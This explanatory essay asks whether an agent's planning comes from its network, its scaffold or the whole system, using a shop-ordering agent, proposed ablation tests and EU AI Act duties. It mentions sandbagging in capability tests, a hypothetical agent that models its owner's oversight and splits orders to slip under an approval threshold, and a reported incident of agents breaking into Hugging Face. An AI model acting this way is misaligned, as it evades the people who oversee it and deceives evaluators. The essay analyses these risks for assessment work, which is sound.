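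Riegler and colleagues reach that conclusion about one of their own experiments. They put a very small language model into a pipeline of conventional security tools, which found every weakness they had planted in a test program. Without the hand-built parts, the same model found almost none. They had repeatedly adjusted the pipeline against those weaknesses, so its perfect result is poor evidence about other software. The gap between the two results is better evidence, because tuning the pipeline wouldn't help the model when it runs without it. However, they tested only one program and one size of model, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether a larger model would close the gap without the pipeline.

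The composite system is what acts. If the shop runs out of milk, the cause is an order, and the network, the simulator and the software that submitted the order all contributed to it. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that any workable safety case for a neural network has to cover the whole system, including an outer device that can veto the network's outputs. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, offer a practical version of the composite view from GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency. They trace each risk to one of three sources:

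- a component, meaning the language model, its instructions, its tools or its memory;
- the design, which covers how agents connect to each other, what each may access and who monitors them;
- a capability, meaning an action that the whole system can take on its own, such as running code or making a payment.

In one of their examples, a badly built tool doesn't check whether a user has permission for an action, and they attribute this failure to the tool. An assessor can therefore treat the composite system as the thing that acts and still say which part is at fault.

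The argument for judging the network by its best feasible scaffold is that scaffolds are easy to change after release. Riegler and colleagues point out that a developer's evaluation gives only a lower bound, because somebody else may get more out of the network than the developer did with its own prompts, tools and budget. But this standard needs a limit. Otherwise, a network that can copy a number from a simulator into an order form would get credit for the best simulator anyone could ever write. The assessor therefore has to state how much money, time and skill the scaffold's builder has.

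### What each view measures

Let C(N, H) be the score of network N in scaffold H, with the tools counted as part of H. Let H₀ be a bare scaffold, which gives the network instructions and memory but no simulator and no way to run code. An assessor of the shop agent would report one of the following:

- for the network, C(N, H₀), which is 40;
- for the scaffold, C(N, H) − C(N, H₀), which is 50;
- for the composite system, C(N, H), which is 90;
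- for the network under its best scaffold, the largest value of C(N, H′) for any scaffold H′ that somebody could build within the stated budget.

The last number is at least 90 here, assuming the existing scaffold is within the budget. Nobody can try every possible scaffold, so an evaluator can only find a lower bound for this number.

The 50 points measure how much the simulator adds when the stronger network is present, which is different from its share of the work. Suppose a weaker network scores 35 with the simulator and 30 without it. Replacing the weaker network with the stronger one while keeping the simulator adds 55 points, and adding the simulator to the stronger network adds 50. These gains sum to 105, but the total gain from the weaker network alone to the finished agent is only 60. An assessor can't use the two gains to divide the credit because each depends on the other part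 being present.

### Three tests

The three tests below are this reference's proposal, not an established method. Each test changes what the agent can use, then measures its score again.

The evaluator takes away the simulator and the ability to run code, but leaves the instructions and memory alone, since poor memory would also lower the score. If the agent could still run code, it might write a replacement, as the control agents did when Wu tried to measure a scaffold's effect. The shop agent's score drops from 90 to 40. A fixed rule that repeats last week's order scores 30, so the network predicts a little by itself, but far too little to explain the score of 90.

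The evaluator replaces the simulator with a competitor's product that does the same job but has a different input format. The agent scores 87, so it doesn't depend on one company's program. Khoo and colleagues give a reason to expect this result, since they point out that many tools support the same action. One tool can also support many actions, so they recommend assessing what a system can do instead of writing rules for each tool.

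The evaluator can also swap in a simulator with a deliberate mistake, such as a rule that milk keeps twice as long as it does. If the agent orders too much milk, its prediction came from the tool. If it cuts back after two weeks of over-ordering, although the simulator still recommends the larger order, another part of the agent is checking the tool against what happens. The evaluator would then credit the simulator with the prediction and the rest of the agent with the correction.

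To test whether the agent can build its own simulator, the evaluator puts it in an isolated container with a Python interpreter and the shop's past sales and deliveries, but no simulator and no internet from which to download one. If the agent writes a program, checks it against the sales records and scores 80, then withdrawing the company's simulator lowers its score by 10 points when it can run code, compared with 50 when it can't.

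The evaluator should run the sandbox test twice, once without mentioning a simulator and once with an instruction to build one. The first run shows whether the agent tends to build a simulator unprompted, and the second shows whether it can.

The table shows what different combinations of results would imply.

| Without the simulator or code | In the empty sandbox | With another simulator | Main source of the world model | What would stop the planning |
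|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score holds | Any result | Any result | The network | Removing tools would not stop it |
| Score falls | Rebuilds it | Any result | The network, given an interpreter and records | Removing simulators and code execution |
| Score falls | Fails | Score holds | Any adequate simulator | Blocking every simulator of that kind |
| Score falls | Fails | Score falls | This simulator and the software fitted to it | Removing this simulator |

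The shop agent belongs in the second row. An agent that buys forecasts of how people will react probably belongs in the third, because several companies sell such forecasts and the agent couldn't easily write a replacement. Cutting off one seller would do little to stop it.

A failure in the sandbox is weaker evidence than a success. A success shows that the network can build the simulator under at least one set of conditions, but a network that fails might succeed with more time, a better prompt or a second attempt, or might be underperforming on purpose. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which guides developers of the most capable networks, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. An assessor shouldn't put an agent in the last two rows because it failed in a single afternoon of testing.

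### Stating which part a finding is about

Two recent proposals would make assessments more specific. Zhu and Cai propose that every reported result should concern a configured system:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the network, which Zhu and Cai call the model, and H is the scaffold, which they call the harness. E is the environment the system operates in, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. For the shop agent, E includes the ordering system and the shop's stock, and U is the shop's owner. U matters because the same software is more dangerous with more authority. A mistaken prediction wastes somebody's time if the agent can only recommend orders, but it leaves the shop with too much milk if the agent can place them. Zhu and Cai keep the people the system affects separate from U, since the shop's customers, for example, never agreed to the agent's use.

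The notation doesn't specify where an outside simulator belongs. Zhu and Cai's definition puts planners, verifiers and the descriptions of tools in the harness, but it doesn't list the tools themselves. An assessor could put the shop's simulator in H, because the company built it as part of the product, and a paid forecasting service in E, because someone else runs it. Listing each simulator separately, with its owner and version, would avoid the problem.

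Riegler and colleagues ask for something narrower. They write that any assessment behind a decision to restrict, buy or certify a system "has to say which component it is crediting". This seems right, and it also suggests that the best answer depends on the decision:

- A company deciding whether to publish a network's weights should credit the network with what it could do in the best feasible scaffold, because it will have no control over the scaffolds that other people build.
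- A shop deciding whether to let the agent place orders should assess the composite system, because that is what it will be running.
- An engineer choosing a safeguard needs to know which part supplies the predictions, because removing any other part may not help.

One drawback is that one agent can then receive different findings. The shop agent "plans with a world model" as a product, "barely predicts stock" as the network alone, and "can build a stock simulator" as the network with an interpreter. These findings are compatible, but someone who sees only the second could wrongly conclude that the network is harmless in every product.

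### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates both networks and the products that contain them, under different names that the European Commission's *Article 3* defines. A "general-purpose AI model" "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can become part of many other products. An "AI system" is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

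The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that AI models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. An AI agent usually contains at least one general-purpose model and usually counts as an AI system. Under the Act, GPT-5.5 would therefore be a model, and the agent that played m0r0 would be a system.

The Act ties systemic risk, its most serious category of risk for general-purpose AI, to the model. It defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But the European Commission says that a model's use of tools or its level of autonomy "can be decisive" when officials assess whether it carries systemic risk.

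The Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to meet their duties under the Act, covers even more of the scaffold. Its safety chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", but the assessment should include, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee, "other software into which the model may be integrated" and the computing power available when it runs. The Code's definition of "model" also covers many versions, including "versions with access to different tools", so the bare network and the network with a simulator can be two versions of the same model. An assessor could correctly credit "the model" with planning under the Code, even if only the version with the simulator can plan.

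The Code lists long-horizon planning and tool use among a model's capabilities. It lists "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" separately, as an affordance, which is roughly something a set-up allows a model to do. Being able to call a simulator is therefore a capability, while having one available is an affordance. The Code treats both as possible sources of systemic risk, so a developer has to consider the simulator whichever of the two explains the agent's planning.

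The operative duty concerns elicitation. Developers who sign the Code agree to use techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", such as adapting scaffolding and tools. At a minimum, they must do two things:

1. "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", meaning the people who might use the model for harm in the scenario under study;
2. "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)", based on products that the developer plans or considers, and on known products that use similar models.

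The Code defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This comes close to judging the network under its best feasible scaffold, where the resources of likely misusers and the known uses of similar models determine how much scaffolding to allow. For example, if food-ordering agents commonly used simulators, a developer who knew this and couldn't rule out a similar use of its network would have to test the network with a simulator.

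The same Code also calls for information about scaffolds. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* interprets it as requiring the system prompts (standing instructions) of all the developer's own AI systems that use the model. Developers must also keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only as far as they know. Neither the prompts nor the description would cover a simulator added by a customer the developer doesn't know about.

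### Who assesses a scaffold that somebody else built?

That customer may have no duty to assess the result either. The Act calls a company that builds an AI model into its own AI system a "downstream provider". The heaviest duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones, and the shop agent probably isn't one of them. The EU has also postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models with systemic risk since August 2026.

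Riegler and colleagues argue that existing law has no clear place for people who assemble scaffolds. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a model counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a scaffold takes no training compute, so it never reaches that threshold. They think the duty to assess should go to whoever controls the system and can foresee what it will do. They find the same principle in other EU law, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, under which a manufacturer that builds a component into a product must check the component and remains responsible for the security of the whole product.

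One reply is that the Act already covers anyone who puts an AI system into service. Riegler and colleagues answer that this duty may never arise for the many scaffolds that exist only for internal use. Their answer is only partly convincing, since the Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". It works better for scaffolds that evaluators build purely for testing. They also note that the rule on substantial changes to a high-risk system applies only if such a system is already on the market, and it's unclear that an open network would qualify.

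They propose that the network's developer share the work with the scaffold's builder by publishing its results as a lower bound and saying which prompts, tools and scaffolds it used. This would help a shop that adds a simulator to the network. If the developer reports testing the network without a simulator, the shop can tell that the developer's planning results don't cover the shop's product.

### What the companies' frameworks assess

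OpenAI states its main findings about networks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its approach to "tracking and preparing for frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, "one of our upcoming models", and concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The conclusion is about Astra itself, although the evaluations covered "agentic coding" as well as cybersecurity, and coding agents work through a scaffold.

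Later that month, OpenAI began rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to the EU Code and Californian law, but the company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

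OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives more weight to the whole system. The company now evaluates "both models and safeguards at each stage" of development, and asks whether the combined protections are enough for "the model's capabilities and access". What the network can access depends on its scaffold. So OpenAI credits dangerous abilities to the network, but safety to the network and its surroundings together. This is cautious because findings about the network carry over to new scaffolds, while safeguards may not.

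The same document also gives a reason not to rely on the scaffold view. OpenAI writes that the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. A company that plans to remove an agent's simulator is relying on the same kind of barrier, because the removal only works if the agent can't reach the simulator some other way or find another one.

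Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Riegler and colleagues describe, takes the scaffold into account in a narrower area. It rates ways of getting round a network's safeguards from 0 to 4. A method gets 0 if people could do much the same thing within a reasonable time using a public tool, in a comparable scaffold and without extra expert help. Comparing results in equivalent scaffolds avoids crediting the network with what the scaffold contributes. An evaluator could do the same for planning by comparing two networks with the same simulator.

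Developers' elicitation practices are harder to compare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's duty with what eight developers report, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its examples include flexible token limits in cyber tests and scoring that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works. Both give the network more chances to succeed, which helps avoid an artificially low score. But a network that can't simulate a shop in its own reasoning might fail five times in a row and then succeed on the first attempt with an interpreter, so an assessor also needs to know which tools the network had.

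### Is a model that people can read safer?

If an agent's world model is a program, people can read it to see what the agent expects, which could count in favour of agents with outside models. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument about language agents, which store goals and plans as ordinary text that people can read.

Worden gives a more general argument for readable models. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 answers are right, because we have no theory of how the table was made. People trust a pocket calculator because a simple theory of how it works covers every pair of numbers. Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table, because a full theory of it would have to list billions of connection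 strengths. He therefore wants engineers to build world models as conventional software and use them to check a network's proposals.

Worden goes too far in claiming that nobody could ever develop a useful theory of a neural network. A theory doesn't have to describe every part, and physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Richens and colleagues' method recovers transition probabilities from an agent's choices, so an observer can learn something general about the agent without reading its weights. But Worden's practical point still holds, since an engineer can currently check a 200-line stock simulator far more thoroughly than the network that calls it.

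Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a design that uses a separate world model as a safeguard. As Worden describes it, Bengio's "Scientist AI" forms theories from evidence but doesn't act on the world. A second component uses the theories to answer questions about what an action would cause, giving several possible outcomes with their probabilities. These answers could be used to block dangerous actions proposed by other AI systems. For example, if the shop agent proposed ordering 500 litres of milk, the Scientist AI might give an 80% chance that most of it would spoil, and the scaffold could refuse the order.

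An agent that writes its own simulator also has a readable model, but it uses that model to pursue its goals, whereas the model in Bengio's design checks the agent. A coding agent can change its simulator at any time. People could review the shop's official simulator once and keep a record of changes, but an agent may write a new one for each task and delete it afterwards. Reading them all would take a lot of work, and a company that had another network read them would have to trust that network.

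A readable simulator also doesn't show everything that affects the agent's choices. It predicts what an order would do to the stock, but the agent's objective may be in its instructions or its weights. The agent may also make most of its moves without a recommendation from the program, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Lehmann and colleagues' tests.

Reading an agent's programs can still reveal a problem. Suppose the shop's owner has to approve any order above £1,000, and the agent's simulator contains a variable for the chance that the owner looks at an order. If the program also tests splitting a £1,500 order into two smaller ones, a reader can see that the agent is modelling its oversight and looking for a way round it. The same prediction would be much harder to find inside a network, which is a good reason to keep every program an agent writes, including those it deletes. But not finding such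 a variable wouldn't prove much, because the agent could make that prediction in the network and use the program only for milk orders.

The advantage is smallest where Carlsmith's argument depends on it most. Worden argues that a world model used as a safeguard has to cover people and society as well as physics, because many of the harmful effects of AI systems are social. But predictions of how people would react will probably come from a network, as in today's forecasting systems, and not from rules that engineers can check. People can read the network's explanation of its forecast, but that explanation may not describe how the network produced the forecast.
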